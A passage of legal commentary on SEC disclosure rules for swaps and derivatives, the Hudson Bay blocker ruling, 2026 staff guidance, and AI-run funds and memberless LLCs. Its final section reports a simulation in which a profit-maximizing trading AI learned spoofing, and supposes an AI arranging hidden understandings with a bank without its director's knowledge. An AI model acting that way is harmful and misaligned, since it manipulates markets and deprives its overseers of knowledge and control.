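Some contracts state only a dollar amount, so only the second calculation is possible for them. For cash-settled call options on 12 million shares, with a share price of $50 and a delta of 0.5, the first calculation gives 12 million × 0.5, or 6 million shares. The second gives $600 million ÷ $50 × 0.5, which is also 6 million. Investors would have had to repeat the calculation every day if delta varied, and they could not have subtracted short positions.

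However, the formula did not apply to security-based swaps, so it would not have covered an ordinary total return swap on one company's shares. The SEC left swaps out because it expected Rule 10B-1 to make them public and thought a second report unnecessary. Excluding them also meant that the SEC did not have to make the findings that Section 13(o) requires. Rule 13d-3(e) would mainly have affected contracts such as the cash-settled options that Porsche held on Volkswagen. It was meant to stop investors from switching to options to avoid Schedule 10B.

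The two proposals depended on each other because Rule 13d-3(e) alone would not have covered the contracts that TCI and Archegos used. Archegos had no known control purpose anyway.

### What the SEC adopted in October 2023

The final amendments, Release 33-11253, are less strict than the proposals on almost every deadline.

| Filing | Old deadline | Proposed in 2022 | Adopted in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
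| First Schedule 13D | 10 days | 5 days | 5 business days |
| Amended Schedule 13D | "Promptly" | 1 business day | 2 business days |
| First Schedule 13G, institutions and exempt holders | 45 days after the end of the year | 5 business days after the end of the month | 45 days after the end of the quarter |
| First Schedule 13G, other passive investors | 10 days | 5 days | 5 business days |

Shortening the deadline from ten calendar days to five business days took away only one to three days of trading, ignoring holidays. Under the old rule, a deadline that fell on a weekend moved to Monday, so an investor had six to eight business days to file, depending on the day of the week on which it passed 5 percent. The SEC's original proposal would have left the investor with three to five business days.

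The change for institutions is larger. An institution that stayed at or below 10 percent could previously hold more than 5 percent all year, sell down on the last day of December and never file. It can still avoid filing under the new rule, but only by selling down every quarter, which costs more and disrupts a long-term investment. The SEC admitted it lacked evidence that the practice was widespread. It chose a 45-day deadline to match Form 13F, which 84 percent of the institutions that filed a Schedule 13G in 2022 also had to file.

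The new Schedule 13D deadline took effect in February 2024 and the new Schedule 13G deadlines that September, according to a timetable on JD Supra. Since December 18, 2024, investors have also had to file both forms, except for exhibits, in a machine-readable format, so anyone can use a program to collect the figures from thousands of filings.

#### Derivatives on the form

Item 6 of Schedule 13D covers the filer's contracts relating to the company's securities. The SEC thought the item's old wording could suggest that filers did not have to disclose some derivatives there. According to another summary on JD Supra, the new wording includes cash-settled swaps and options, even if the company had no part in issuing them.

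Item 6 helps readers of a Schedule 13D, but it doesn't require anyone to file one. Schedule 13G has no equivalent item, so a passive investor that owns 6 percent of a company can leave out its swaps.

#### Guidance in place of two rules

Instead of adopting Rule 13d-3(e), the SEC issued guidance that extends its three tests from 2011 to cash-settled derivatives other than swaps. The law firm Pillsbury says this clarifies how the existing rules can apply. A contract that is cash-settled on paper may still give a right to acquire shares if the two sides have an understanding to that effect. An oral assurance like the one LVMH obtained from Nexgen in June 2010 could be evidence of such an understanding.

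The guidance is much narrower than the proposed rule it replaced. Under Rule 13d-3(e), the SEC would have had to prove only that an investor with enough exposure had a control purpose, which activists often announce publicly. Under the guidance, the SEC has to prove that the investor has power over the shares, a right to acquire them or a scheme to evade the reporting requirements. An investor that wants to replace the board can hold cash-settled options on 12 percent of the company without meeting any of these tests.

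The SEC also dropped most of its proposals on groups. Under one of them, an investor who told others about its coming Schedule 13D to get them to buy would have formed a group with those who bought. This might not have applied to Christopher Hohn's recommendation of CSX to another hedge fund, because his fund, TCI, did not believe at the time that it had anything to file. In its guidance, the SEC repeated that investors can act as a group without an express agreement. It did adopt a smaller rule that treats shares one member buys after a group forms as purchases by the group.

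### The 12 percent investor under each set of rules

The investor in the opening example had swaps on 12 million of a company's 100 million shares, split equally among three banks. At $50 a share, the total notional amount was $600 million.

Under Rule 10B-1, the percentage limit for this company was 5 million shares and the dollar limit was equivalent to 6 million, so the lower percentage limit would have applied. The investor's contract with the first bank, for 4 million shares, would not have required a filing. The second contract would have raised the total to 8 million, with a Schedule 10B due the next business day. The investor could have signed with all three banks on the same day, before anyone read the filing. But the banks would probably still have been buying shares to hedge the contracts when the filing came out, and sellers could have asked for a higher price.

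| Position | If the SEC had adopted both proposals | Under the adopted rules |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps on 12 million shares | Schedule 10B after 1 business day | No filing |
| The same swaps and 4.9 million shares | Schedule 10B after 1 business day | No filing |
| The same swaps and 5.1 million shares, seeking influence | Schedule 10B, and Schedule 13D after 5 days | Schedule 13D after 5 business days, listing the swaps |
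| The same swaps and 5.1 million shares, passive | Schedule 10B and Schedule 13G | Schedule 13G, without the swaps |
| Cash-settled options on 12 million shares, delta 0.5, seeking influence | Schedule 13D after 5 days, for 6 million shares | No filing |

The table assumes that the investor has no power over the banks' shares, no right to acquire them and no scheme to evade.

The proposals would have reversed the usual advantage of swaps by requiring a swap investor to file several days before someone who bought shares. Under the adopted rules, an investor can have exposure to 16.9 percent of the company without filing. If it then buys another 200,000 shares to gain influence, it must disclose the whole position. Item 6 therefore gives an investor with large swaps an extra reason to stop buying shares just below 5 percent.

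### The dispute over faster filing

The SEC's main argument for an earlier deadline was that people who sell after a buyer passes 5 percent but before it files lack important information. Companies such as FedEx, labor unions and the pension manager TIAA supported the change. The unions pointed out that a pension fund selling during the ten days the old rule allowed for filing misses the rise in share price that usually follows an activist's filing.

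The accounting professors Edward Swanson, Glen Young and Christopher Yust replied with data showing that the price generally rises before the filing, so these sellers already get part of the benefit. They still miss the rest, because the price tends to rise again once the filing appears. The fund manager Irenic Capital argued that nobody forces these shareholders to sell and that they have the same information from the company as the buyer. But as Manuel Cohen had told Congress, the seller does not know what the buyer intends.

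Opponents such as the law professors Alan Schwartz and Steven Shavell were more worried that earlier filing would reduce the reward for research. Jeffrey Gordon, a law professor at Columbia, thought the effect would be worst at small and medium-sized companies, where an activist needs a larger percentage of the shares to cover its costs.

This objection is sound in principle, but it matters little because the deadline the SEC adopted is so mild. Suppose 1 million of the example company's shares trade each day, and a buyer can take a fifth of them without moving the price. If the buyer loses one to three days, it buys 200,000 to 600,000 fewer shares at the old price. If disclosure then raises the price by $5, the buyer misses a gain of $1 million to $3 million, but it still makes $25 million on its first 5 million shares. The benefit to sellers is just as modest. An investor with swaps on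 12 million shares, whom the deadline does not affect, would make $60 million from the same price rise.

The two sides also disagreed about how investors used the old ten-day deadline. Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, said that many investors filed early and that many activists succeed with less than 5 percent. AIMA answered that investors file early when they have already bought as much as they want, so their filings are not evidence about those still buying. AIMA is right, but its point also means that a shorter deadline affects fewer investors than its opponents suggested.

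Wachtell Lipton reported that activism had grown in countries with stricter disclosure rules than the United States. The activist fund Elliott Management replied that activism is still less common in those countries. Either comparison shows little about the effect of disclosure rules, because the countries also differ in their company law and in how easily shareholders can replace directors.

Part of the debate was over whether activism is good for companies. The unions cited a study in which companies gained value for three years after a hedge fund campaign and lost it in the fourth and fifth. They also cited evidence of lower employment and research spending. The law professors Robert Bishop and Frank Partnoy criticized the study on company value because employment at the targeted companies had been falling for years before the funds arrived. A simple comparison with other companies would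 wrongly attribute that decline to the funds.

A few opponents challenged the SEC's authority. The scholar Bernard Sharfman, citing *Piper v. Chris-Craft*, argued that the Williams Act exists only to protect shareholders facing a cash tender offer. This was a weak objection to shortening the deadline, because the Dodd-Frank Act had expressly allowed the SEC to do so.

Swanson, Young and Yust warned that activists with less time to buy shares might rely more on total return swaps and call options. Their warning applies to the SEC's final amendments, which shortened the deadline for disclosing share stakes but left the treatment of cash-settled derivatives unchanged, making the derivatives slightly more attractive.

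### The dispute over counting derivatives

Henry Hu, one of the two professors who had collected the early cases of hidden ownership, supported Rule 13d-3(e). So did associations of corporate secretaries and investor relations officers. They described a fund that had used derivatives, reportedly forward purchase contracts, to hide an interest it later turned into a profitable reported stake.

Elliott called the proposal a "solution in search of a problem" and said there was no evidence of harm in the market. This criticism had some force, because the SEC relied mostly on what investors and dealers might do. Several commenters added that dealers do not ask their clients how to vote or when to sell, and that standard contracts rule this out. Records from the CSX trial support the commenters on voting, but also show that dealers did not need instructions to trade in step with TCI's swaps. Contract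 terms can also change, as when LVMH had a restriction removed from its contract with Crédit Agricole.

Others objected that the purpose test's phrase "influencing control" was too vague for investors to tell easily when it applied. The SEC answered that investors already apply the same words when they decide whether they may use Schedule 13G. That is true, but an investor who misjudges that question files the wrong form, while one who misjudged it under proposed Rule 13d-3(e) would have filed nothing.

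The cost of daily delta calculations also came up, as it later did in Australia. The Investment Company Institute, which represents mutual funds, pointed out that many other federal and state laws, and many private contracts, use the term beneficial ownership, so a wider definition could have had effects that the SEC had not examined. Rule 10B-1 would have avoided this problem by requiring a report without calling anyone a beneficial owner.

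The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee thought the two proposals could confuse the market and make compliance difficult, and it recommended coordinating them better. An investor with both swaps and options on the same company would have had to file two forms with different thresholds and deadlines, and only one of the forms would have depended on the investor's purpose.

### The withdrawal of Rule 10B-1

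In June 2023 the SEC (2023) reopened the comment period on Rule 10B-1 and published a staff analysis of the proposed thresholds for equity swaps. Snow (2023), in *The SEC's Proposed Rule for Reporting Large Security-Based Swap Positions*, observed that the rule would add to an already crowded set of reporting requirements. Rule 10B-1 was still pending when the SEC dropped Rule 13d-3(e) that October, so public reports of large swap positions remained possible.

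The SEC withdrew proposed Rule 10B-1 in June 2025, along with other unfinished proposals from the previous administration. It had then abandoned both of its proposals on derivatives. The SEC said it did not intend to issue final rules on any of the withdrawn proposals and would issue a new proposal if it returned to a subject.

SEC staff addressed cash-settled swaps again in July 2026, in answers that National Law Review considered generally consistent with what the market already understood. Section 10B(d) is still in force, so a future SEC could again propose requiring public reports of large swap positions.

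## The Bed Bath & Beyond ruling and the SEC staff's 2026 swap guidance

After the SEC dropped its proposals on derivatives, the anti-evasion rule, Rule 13d-3(b), was the main legal risk for a US investor who held only cash-settled swaps. Judge Kaplan had applied the rule to TCI in 2008, largely because the fund wanted to avoid filing. In 2011, Judge Winter wrote that wanting to avoid filing was not enough to trigger the rule, but he wrote only for himself. On July 7, 2026, a unanimous Second Circuit panel adopted his reasoning in a case about the bankrupt retailer Bed Bath & Beyond. Two days later, SEC staff published three answers on total return swaps that take a similar view.

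### A rescue financing with a cap

In early 2023, Bed Bath & Beyond was running out of cash. In a prospectus dated February 7, it offered preferred stock convertible into common shares, along with warrants to buy common shares and warrants to buy more preferred stock. Each preferred share cost $9,500 after a $500 discount, so the 23,685 on sale brought in about $225 million before fees. The company could force holders to exercise the preferred-stock warrants unless a bankruptcy event occurred. According to the law firm site srfc.law, the arrangement could have raised up to $800 million more in the following months.

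The hedge fund manager Hudson Bay Capital bought securities covering almost 98 percent of the common shares underlying the offering, and 28 other investors had the rest. Weiss and Ronalds-Hannon (2024) summarize the company's later complaint in *Bed Bath & Beyond sues Hudson Bay, claiming hedge fund's 'funny math'*. The complaint alleged that Hudson Bay paid $202.5 million for securities it could turn into $445 million of common stock at no further cost, or about 46 cents for each dollar of stock.

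These terms risked making Hudson Bay a 10 percent owner under Section 16, which would have required it to give up any profits from buying and selling within six months, known as short-swing profits. Hudson Bay planned to convert and sell quickly, and its conversion rights, which count toward ownership along with any shares it held, covered far more than 10 percent of the stock.

The contracts therefore contained blockers, clauses that barred Hudson Bay from beneficially owning more than 9.99 percent of the common stock at any one time. A conversion that took it over the cap would be "null and void and treated as if never made," and Hudson Bay could not vote or transfer any excess shares. Hudson Bay had to certify with each request that it would stay below the cap.

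An investor capped at 9.99 percent can still pass the 5 percent disclosure threshold. But under the old year-end deadline for Schedule 13G, a qualifying institution that stayed below 10 percent could avoid filing by selling before the end of the year. The complaint alleged that Hudson Bay wanted to keep its involvement quiet because it feared the small investors who had joined forces against hedge funds over the retailer GameStop. Hudson Bay called the lawsuit baseless and said it had never owned more than 10 percent.

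### How repeated conversion gets around the cap

The cap limits what the investor holds at one moment, so each sale makes room for another conversion. New shares also increase the company's total, which makes the next conversion slightly larger. An investor who starts with no shares can convert up to this limit:

new shares ÷ (shares outstanding + new shares) = 9.99 percent

That is about 11.1 percent of the shares outstanding before the conversion. In this example, a company starts with 1,000 shares, and the investor sells everything after each conversion.

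| Round | Shares outstanding before | New shares | Investor's stake before selling | New shares so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 110 | 9.91% | 110 |
| 2 | 1,110 | 123 | 9.98% | 233 |
| 3 | 1,233 | 136 | 9.93% | 369 |
| 7 | 1,875 | 208 | 9.99% | 1,083 |

After seven rounds the investor has bought and sold more shares than the company originally had, without ever holding 10 percent. If each share cost 60 cents and sold for $1, the investor would have made $433, compared with $44 from a single conversion. In practice, so many new shares would push the price down and reduce the later profits.

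Hudson Bay submitted 90 conversion and exercise requests, 15 of them in the first two days, and sold the shares from each request before making the next, according to Ervine's *Sections 13 & 16* (2025). The number of shares outstanding doubled within two weeks. ABI's *Bed Bath & Beyond Stock Falls 21%, Complicating Further Fundraising* reported that the count rose from 117 million in late January to at least 335 million on March 15, and that the share price fell to 81 cents. The price had been $3.05 just before the offering. About ten conversions at the cap would have produced that increase in shares, so most of Hudson Bay's requests were probably much smaller.

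ABF Journal reported that by the end of March the company had raised $360 million of equity and was ending the offering. It filed for bankruptcy in April. Its successor, called Butterfly, sued Hudson Bay in May 2024 for about $310 million of profits.

This method works well for making money but is poorly suited to gaining control. Hudson Bay gave up the votes on each batch when it sold the shares, and it could never vote more than 9.99 percent. An investor who wanted control would have had to keep the shares, and the blocker would then have stopped further conversions. TCI's swaps were better suited to gaining control because the banks could hold a large block of shares for as long as the contracts lasted.

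### Three tests for a sham blocker

The trial court dismissed the lawsuit in September 2025, and the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal in *20230930-DK-Butterfly-1 Inc. v. HBC Invs. LLC* (2026). The Second Circuit had held in *Levy v. Southbrook* (2001) that a binding cap keeps an investor from becoming a 10 percent owner, but that courts should disregard a cap that is a sham. It drew three tests from that case: whether the investor can waive the cap in its sole discretion, whether the contract has a way to ensure compliance, and whether the investor ever exceeded the cap.

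Butterfly argued that Hudson Bay and the company could have agreed to remove the blockers at any time. The judges rejected this argument because Hudson Bay could not waive the blockers alone. They noted that the parties to any contract can agree to change it, so Butterfly's reasoning would make almost every clause a sham.

That answer may not help every investor below 5 percent. Hudson Bay's contracts let a holder raise or lower its cap by giving notice, up to a maximum of 9.99 percent. If an investor set its cap at 4.9 percent to avoid filing a Schedule 13D or 13G but could raise it on its own, the cap would seem to fail the waiver test for the 5 percent threshold unless the increase took more than 60 days to take effect.

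Butterfly objected that Hudson Bay monitored its own compliance. A side letter barred the company from asking for more information than the contracts required. The judges thought it sufficient that the contracts automatically canceled any excess and that Hudson Bay certified its holding each time. In *Levy*, the investor's own ability to withdraw an excessive conversion had been enough.

Investors can easily meet this test, which Mundiya, Cosenza and colleagues (2026) call a "low bar" in *Float Like A Butterfly*. Canceling excess shares works only if someone notices the excess, and Hudson Bay was selling its shares almost as soon as it received them. Bed Bath & Beyond had little reason to check, since each warrant exercise could bring in cash it badly needed. A false certification might expose an investor to a lawsuit, but Archegos signed similar confirmations for one of its banks, some of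 which were false.

Butterfly argued that Hudson Bay had exceeded the cap at 9:27 a.m. on February 10, 2023, when its brokerage account held 10.1 percent of the company's stock. The judges excluded shares that Hudson Bay had already agreed to sell, because it no longer had the power to dispose of them. This fits the SEC staff's view that a buyer counts shares from the trade date, not the later delivery date. The judges also noted that, based on trading records attached to the complaint, Hudson Bay appeared to be below the cap at the end of each day.

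Mundiya and colleagues read the opinion as measuring ownership at the end of the day. But the judges set aside the morning figure because Hudson Bay had sold the shares, so it is less clear how they would treat a midday excess that an investor had not yet agreed to sell.

Butterfly complained that the trial judge's approach would give "a free pass to essentially any competently drafted blocker." The appeals judges largely accepted that result. They wrote that a comprehensive and binding blocker should generally protect an investor, and that a plaintiff must allege that it failed in practice. That will be hard to do before the plaintiff gets access to the investor's records, particularly if the company agreed not to ask for them.

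### Avoiding disclosure and evading it

Butterfly also relied on Rule 13d-3(b), arguing that Hudson Bay had used the blockers to prevent ownership from vesting as part of a scheme to evade reporting. The argument is strong on a literal reading of the rule, because a blocker's only function is to prevent ownership from vesting.

The judges responded with Winter's distinction between concealing ownership and not having it. In their view, the rule applies when an investor gets the substantial equivalent of an owner's control, or arranges for ownership to vest whenever the investor chooses. An investor may sign a contract that actually keeps it below a threshold, even if the only purpose is to avoid regulation. The judges also cited *Reliance Electric*, which had permitted an investor to structure sales to avoid Section 16. That precedent fit awkwardly when Winter applied it to disclosure, but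 it fit better here because the claim was brought under Section 16.

Butterfly's remaining argument was that the side letter secretly gave Hudson Bay unlimited shares. The judges rejected it because the letter required the company to honor requests only in accordance with the public documents, including the blockers.

The ruling makes Winter's view much more important. The judges had to reject the evasion argument to uphold the dismissal, so trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont have to follow their reading of the rule. However, both sides had cited Winter with approval. Nobody defended Kaplan's broader reading, and the opinion does not discuss it.

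### What the ruling left open

The case was about blockers and short-swing profits. The judges did not decide whether a swap can give an investor the substantial equivalent of control, or what kind of understanding with a dealer would do so. They also did not consider a claim that an investor had failed to file a Schedule 13D.

Their reading of Rule 13d-3(b) should still carry over, since Section 16 borrows its definition of an owner from the disclosure rules. A company suing a swap investor could try to distinguish the case because Hudson Bay's blockers were in public offering documents, while a swap is a private contract that other shareholders never see. The investor could reasonably reply that Hudson Bay had a contractual right to obtain a very large number of shares in successive batches, while the holder of a cash-settled swap has no right to any. If Hudson Bay's arrangement did not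 amount to concealed ownership, an ordinary swap seems even less likely to.

The investor's secrecy does not help the company much either. Winter's test is whether the investor hides ownership, and an investor with only economic exposure has no ownership to hide. A large but purely economic position therefore falls outside the rule even if the investor hides it completely.

Courts elsewhere had already accepted blockers. Mundiya and colleagues cite *Decker v. Advantage Fund*, a 2004 decision by the federal appeals court for the western states, in which a 4.9 percent cap protected investors from Section 16. They also list 2010 rulings in Delaware and New Jersey. These decisions support the use of caps, but they do not settle how a court outside New York would treat a swap.

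### The staff's three answers on swaps

On July 9, 2026, staff in the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance added Questions 105.08 to 105.10 to their published answers on beneficial ownership.

Question 105.08 concerns standard total return swaps, which the staff define as swaps that settle only in cash, mention the shares only to identify what the payments track, and give the investor no voting power, investment power or right to acquire shares. Simply entering into such a swap does not make the investor an owner of the underlying shares, including any that the dealer holds as a hedge. Without some arrangement outside the contract, entering into the swap is also "not, by itself, evidence of a plan or scheme to evade."

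Under Question 105.09, the anti-evasion rule could apply only if the investor uses the swap in connection with an arrangement that prevents ownership from vesting. The staff give two examples of when an investor "may be deemed" an owner: when it uses a swap to direct how the dealer votes its hedge shares, and when it uses one to arrange in advance to acquire those shares.

The last of the three answers, Question 105.10, deals with the investor's state of mind. The staff repeat the position from their 2008 letter to Kaplan that a scheme to evade generally requires an intent to create a false appearance. For a swap, they say, the false appearance would be that the investor's interest "is economic alone." They ask whether the investor knew, or was reckless in not knowing, that the swap would create this impression.

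The 2026 guidance fills a gap in the 2008 letter that had let Kaplan read it as support for his ruling. He had reasoned that the false appearance must be that nobody was accumulating a large position. The staff now reject that reasoning because, in their view, an investor who wants only economic exposure creates no false appearance, however large or secret the position.

The staff's answers only partly resolve Kaplan's complaint about redundancy. An investor who can direct a dealer's votes already has voting power under Rule 13d-3(a), and one who can demand the shares within 60 days already counts as their owner. The anti-evasion rule therefore matters mainly when the investor has an understanding with the dealer but no enforceable right. Under the staff's answers, an oral assurance like the one Nexgen gave LVMH might have made a US investor an owner of the bank's hedge shares. Removing a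 clause that barred the transfer of those shares, as LVMH had done earlier, probably would not have, because the bank had promised nothing.

The answers follow the 2023 guidance on other cash-settled derivatives. Debevoise's *SEC Issues New Beneficial Ownership and Other Guidance* (2026) says they give "meaningful comfort" to investors who use ordinary swaps only for exposure. Ervine's *More on the Recent “Grab Bag of New CFIs”* (2026) reports the view of Alan Dye, who writes about Section 16, that investors worried less about disclosure than about whether a large swap could make them 10 percent owners who had to give up their trading profits. The answers address this worry indirectly, through the shared definition of an owner.

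Another answer the SEC staff gave the same day provides the public with slightly more information. An entity must name in its Schedule 13D any investors who gave it money knowing that it would buy shares in a particular company and campaign there. This applies only if the entity files a Schedule 13D, and standard swaps alone would not require it to file.

### Banks and their clients as a group

A swap investor might also have to file if it and its dealer counted as a group. If the investor in the opening example also owned 4.9 million shares, a group with just one of its three banks would have 8.9 percent of the company, because the bank's 4 million hedge shares would count too.

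In a letter to Bank of America on January 23, 2026, SEC staff said they would not object if a bank concluded that entering into a derivative contract with a client did not by itself make the two a group. O'Melveny's *SEC Interpretive Letter to Bank of America Clarifies Section 13 "Group" Status* (2026) lists the facts the staff relied on. The bank enters into the contracts in the ordinary course of business and decides alone whether and how to hedge. It does not let clients vote its hedge shares or direct their sale, and it never enters into a contract to influence control of a company.

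That last assurance covers only the bank's purpose, so the client could be an activist fund. O'Melveny, which requested the letter with the bank, still advises the parties to consider what the client wants from the company. Mayer Brown's *No-Action Letter on “Group” Reporting under Section 13(d) and 13(g)* emphasizes the bank's independence in hedging. The no-action letter also covers contracts in which one side may transfer shares to the other at settlement, so a transfer alone would not make them a group.

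The staff expressly took no position on whether the client had its own filing duties. It later answered part of that question for standard swaps in Question 105.08.

### TCI under the new answers

Most of the evidence Kaplan used against TCI, such as the finance chief's remarks to the board and the banks' matching trades, would now count for little. It shows that TCI wanted secrecy and could predict what its banks would do, but it does not show an arrangement over votes or shares.

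TCI's dealings with Deutsche Bank would still matter, especially Christopher Hohn's discussions about whether the bank would help in a vote and the movement of CSX shares into the bank around the record dates.

The staff's answers suggest slightly different results on these facts. Under Question 105.10, entering into a swap "for the purpose or effect of indirectly acquiring the power to vote" may be part of a scheme, which could describe a fund that chooses a bank in the hope of getting its votes. But Question 105.09 requires an arrangement, and hoping for votes does not amount to one. Under the two answers together, TCI probably would not have owned the hedge shares unless Deutsche Bank had given it some assurance. Kaplan found the evidence of such an agreement close and was able to avoid deciding whether one existed, but a court today would have to decide.

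Snehal Amin reportedly told CSX that the swaps could become shares at any time, which would also need explaining. The remark would be evidence of an arrangement to acquire the shares if a bank had promised them to TCI, but it would prove much less if Amin was only describing what usually happened or exaggerating to pressure CSX's managers.

The answers do not affect the other issue in the case, whether TCI and 3G had formed a group with respect to the shares they owned outright.

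### How much the staff's views count

The July answers are the Division's interpretations, and the Bank of America letter is a statement that staff will not object on particular facts. Neither is a rule, and a court can disregard them, as Kaplan was prepared to do with the staff's 2008 letter. Even a brief from the Commission has limited weight. In the Bed Bath & Beyond case, the judges declined to adopt the four signs of a sham blocker that the SEC had proposed in *Levy*, although their own tests overlap with three of them. Butterfly had not argued the fourth, that the investor could avoid the cap by transferring its securities to an affiliate.

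The staff can also change its guidance. It has withdrawn one answer in the same collection, and it revised many in 2025. A future Commission could go further and adopt a rule that counts swaps, if it made the findings that Congress requires.

For now, the ruling and the answers each give investors some protection. The ruling binds trial courts in three states but did not involve a swap. The answers do address swaps, though a company could still sue in another part of the country and ask the judge to follow Kaplan. The answers would make that case harder to win, because an investor who had read that a standard swap creates no false appearance, and who had made no side arrangement, could hardly have known that its swap created one.

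Some of the favorable commentary comes from interested parties, including Akin, which represented Hudson Bay. Akin's *Second Circuit Upholds the Validity of Contractual ‘Blockers’* (2026) praises the ruling for giving investors "much-needed certainty." The ruling does give certainty to an investor whose conduct matches its contract. Outsiders have less certainty, because the remaining question is what the investor and its bank told each other, which neither has to publish.

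## Who counts as the owner when an AI system runs the organization

Under the SEC staff's 2026 answers, whether a swap investor must file can depend on what it knew and what it arranged with its bank. Both are hard to establish when an AI system makes the investor's decisions. The basic 5 percent test is easier to apply because it does not depend on anyone's state of mind.

### Whose names go on a Schedule 13D

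The Securities Exchange Act defines a "person" as a human being, a company or a government body. An AI system is none of these, so it cannot be a beneficial owner, but the company whose money it invests can. If a system buys 6 percent of a listed company for a limited liability company (LLC), the LLC has the power to vote and sell the shares. The LLC must file an ownership report even if no human knew about the purchases, just as a customer must if a broker buys too many shares by mistake.

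According to the SEC staff, an investor who has given an adviser all authority to vote and sell its shares must still report them if the investor can revoke that authority within 60 days. An investor who can switch off or overrule an AI system that manages its shares is in much the same position. If the investor gave up that right, a human adviser would still have to file, but an AI system could not, so a court would probably treat the system's decisions as the investor's own.

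A filer that is not a human being must also give information about the people who run or control it. Question 110.10, from July 2026, uses the example of a limited partnership. The filing must cover the partnership, each general partner, anyone who functions as one, and each person controlling those partners. If any of these is a corporation, the filing must also cover its directors and executive officers, whoever controls it, and the directors and officers of any company ultimately in control.

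Question 110.09, on investors who knowingly fund a campaign, adds less. The law firm Lowenstein points out that the filing has to include only these investors' names, unless they have control.

If an AI system runs an organization, a filing under these rules would list people but might not show how the organization makes decisions. Suppose a fund's only director approves every trade an AI system proposes. The filing would correctly name the director but probably not mention the system, because the form covers controlling persons. The system's supplier would appear only if the supplier itself could direct the trades or votes.

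The filing could also be wrong about the fund's plans. A Schedule 13D must disclose a plan to take the company private, for example, and in the staff's view such a plan can exist before the holder has approached the company's managers. An AI system might settle on such a plan weeks before the director learns of it, and the staff's answers do not cover that situation.

None of this arises for an organization that holds only standard cash-settled swaps, because it does not have to file.

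### Companies without human controllers

A fund with a compliant director still has a human in charge on paper. The law professor Shawn Bayern argues that US law also permits a company with nobody in charge, an idea first set out in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) describes the method in four steps:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member, the equivalent of a shareholder.
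2. The LLC adopts an operating agreement under which it does whatever a software system decides.
3. The founder transfers the system's equipment and intellectual property to the LLC.
4. The founder withdraws, leaving the LLC without members.

The LLC can still own property and make contracts, presumably including swaps. Matthew Scherer, another legal writer, objected that courts would not let an LLC continue after its last member had left. Bayern replied that a founder could form two LLCs and make each a member of the other before withdrawing. Alternatively, the LLC could keep human members under an operating agreement they could not in practice change.

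Cross-ownership may answer Scherer, but it is less useful for hiding a stake. Two LLCs that own each other arguably control each other, so a court might add their shareholdings together.

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) took Bayern's argument as a warning, expecting companies without human controllers to do best in crime because there would be nobody to punish. LoPucki also wrote that an investor holding cash-settled derivatives may control a company if the dealer votes its hedge shares as the investor directs. That condition is hard to meet, as the weak evidence about voting in the CSX case shows.

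Bayern wrote that legislatures could easily amend their LLC laws. LoPucki answered that few would want to amend them, because governments compete to register companies, and that a company could move to a jurisdiction that had not done so. Of the eight jurisdictions in LoPucki's survey, all but China and Japan offered some legal route for companies to move in and out.

According to *Legal personhood corporate ownership and formation*, Utah, Tennessee and Wyoming had laws by June 2025 for organizations managed by smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* reports that Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying legal personhood to AI. Such a ban may not stop Bayern's method, because the legal person is the LLC, not the software.

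Delaware requires corporate directors to be human, but enforcement may be weak. LoPucki completed an annual report for a test corporation without naming any director, and Delaware accepted the payment and kept listing the corporation as in good standing.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) instead propose a new type of company for AI systems to run. Identifiable humans would have to own it, and it could act only using a digital certificate, so that anyone harmed could trace its actions to those owners. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib doubt that enough people would adopt it voluntarily. Their proposal would make it easier to find someone responsible for a swap, but it would not require anyone to report the swap publicly.

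A fund whose human director defers to an AI system is probably a greater concern than a memberless LLC. The fund looks ordinary and can file accurate papers, while a bank could refuse the LLC as a client.

### What company registers still cover

Company registers use "beneficial owner" differently, to mean the people who ultimately own or control a company. Under the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, a beneficial owner is always a human being. LoPucki reasoned that an algorithmic entity would therefore have to admit what it was or falsely name someone. Investigators report that people who act as fronts usually confess when the police question them, but a director who really has the legal powers and merely follows a system's advice has no false role to admit.

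In the United States, the Corporate Transparency Act required many companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), but an interim rule exempted US companies in March 2025. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced a final rule on August 11 that made the exemption permanent. FinCEN will also delete the information it already holds about US persons.

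The remaining beneficial ownership reporting requirement covers only certain companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*. These companies report foreign individuals but not Americans. A foreign investment fund reports a single non-US person with substantial control, "if any," according to McDermott's *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements*. Therefore, neither a Delaware LLC run by an AI system nor a Cayman Islands fund whose only controller is American reports anyone.

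Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on October 27, 2026, to restore the requirement and stop the deletion, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. The exemption remains in force while the case proceeds.

The full register would have given investigators a name they may not find elsewhere, though even it would not have revealed anyone's swaps. In an older experiment that LoPucki cites, researchers sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to firms in 181 countries. Almost half of those firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent required no identity documents.

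### Whose knowledge counts as evasion

An AI system might use swaps to avoid disclosure without being told to. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a simulation in which a trading program trained only to maximize profit learned spoofing, which means placing orders to move the price and then canceling them. It would be much easier for a system to learn that swaps keep a position private, since law firms explain this on their websites.

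Under the current US interpretation, choosing swaps to avoid filing is not evasion by itself, so the system's reasons usually do not matter. They could matter if the system reached an understanding with a dealer. For example, it might message a bank's sales desk and receive an informal assurance that the fund can have the hedge shares later, much as Nexgen assured LVMH. If the fund's director never saw the exchange, a court applying the staff's knowledge-or-recklessness test would have to decide whose knowledge counts as the fund's.

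A court could attribute the system's conduct to the fund, as it would an employee's. A court can also attribute an employee's knowledge to the employer, but it is unclear whether an AI system has knowledge to attribute. In dealing with a related problem involving human employees, the House of Lords limited corporate criminal liability in Britain to the acts of people who are the company's "directing mind and will," according to *Algorithmic Criminal Liability in Greenwashing* (2025). If an AI system makes a fraudulent claim and no officer is at fault, a prosecution may fail.

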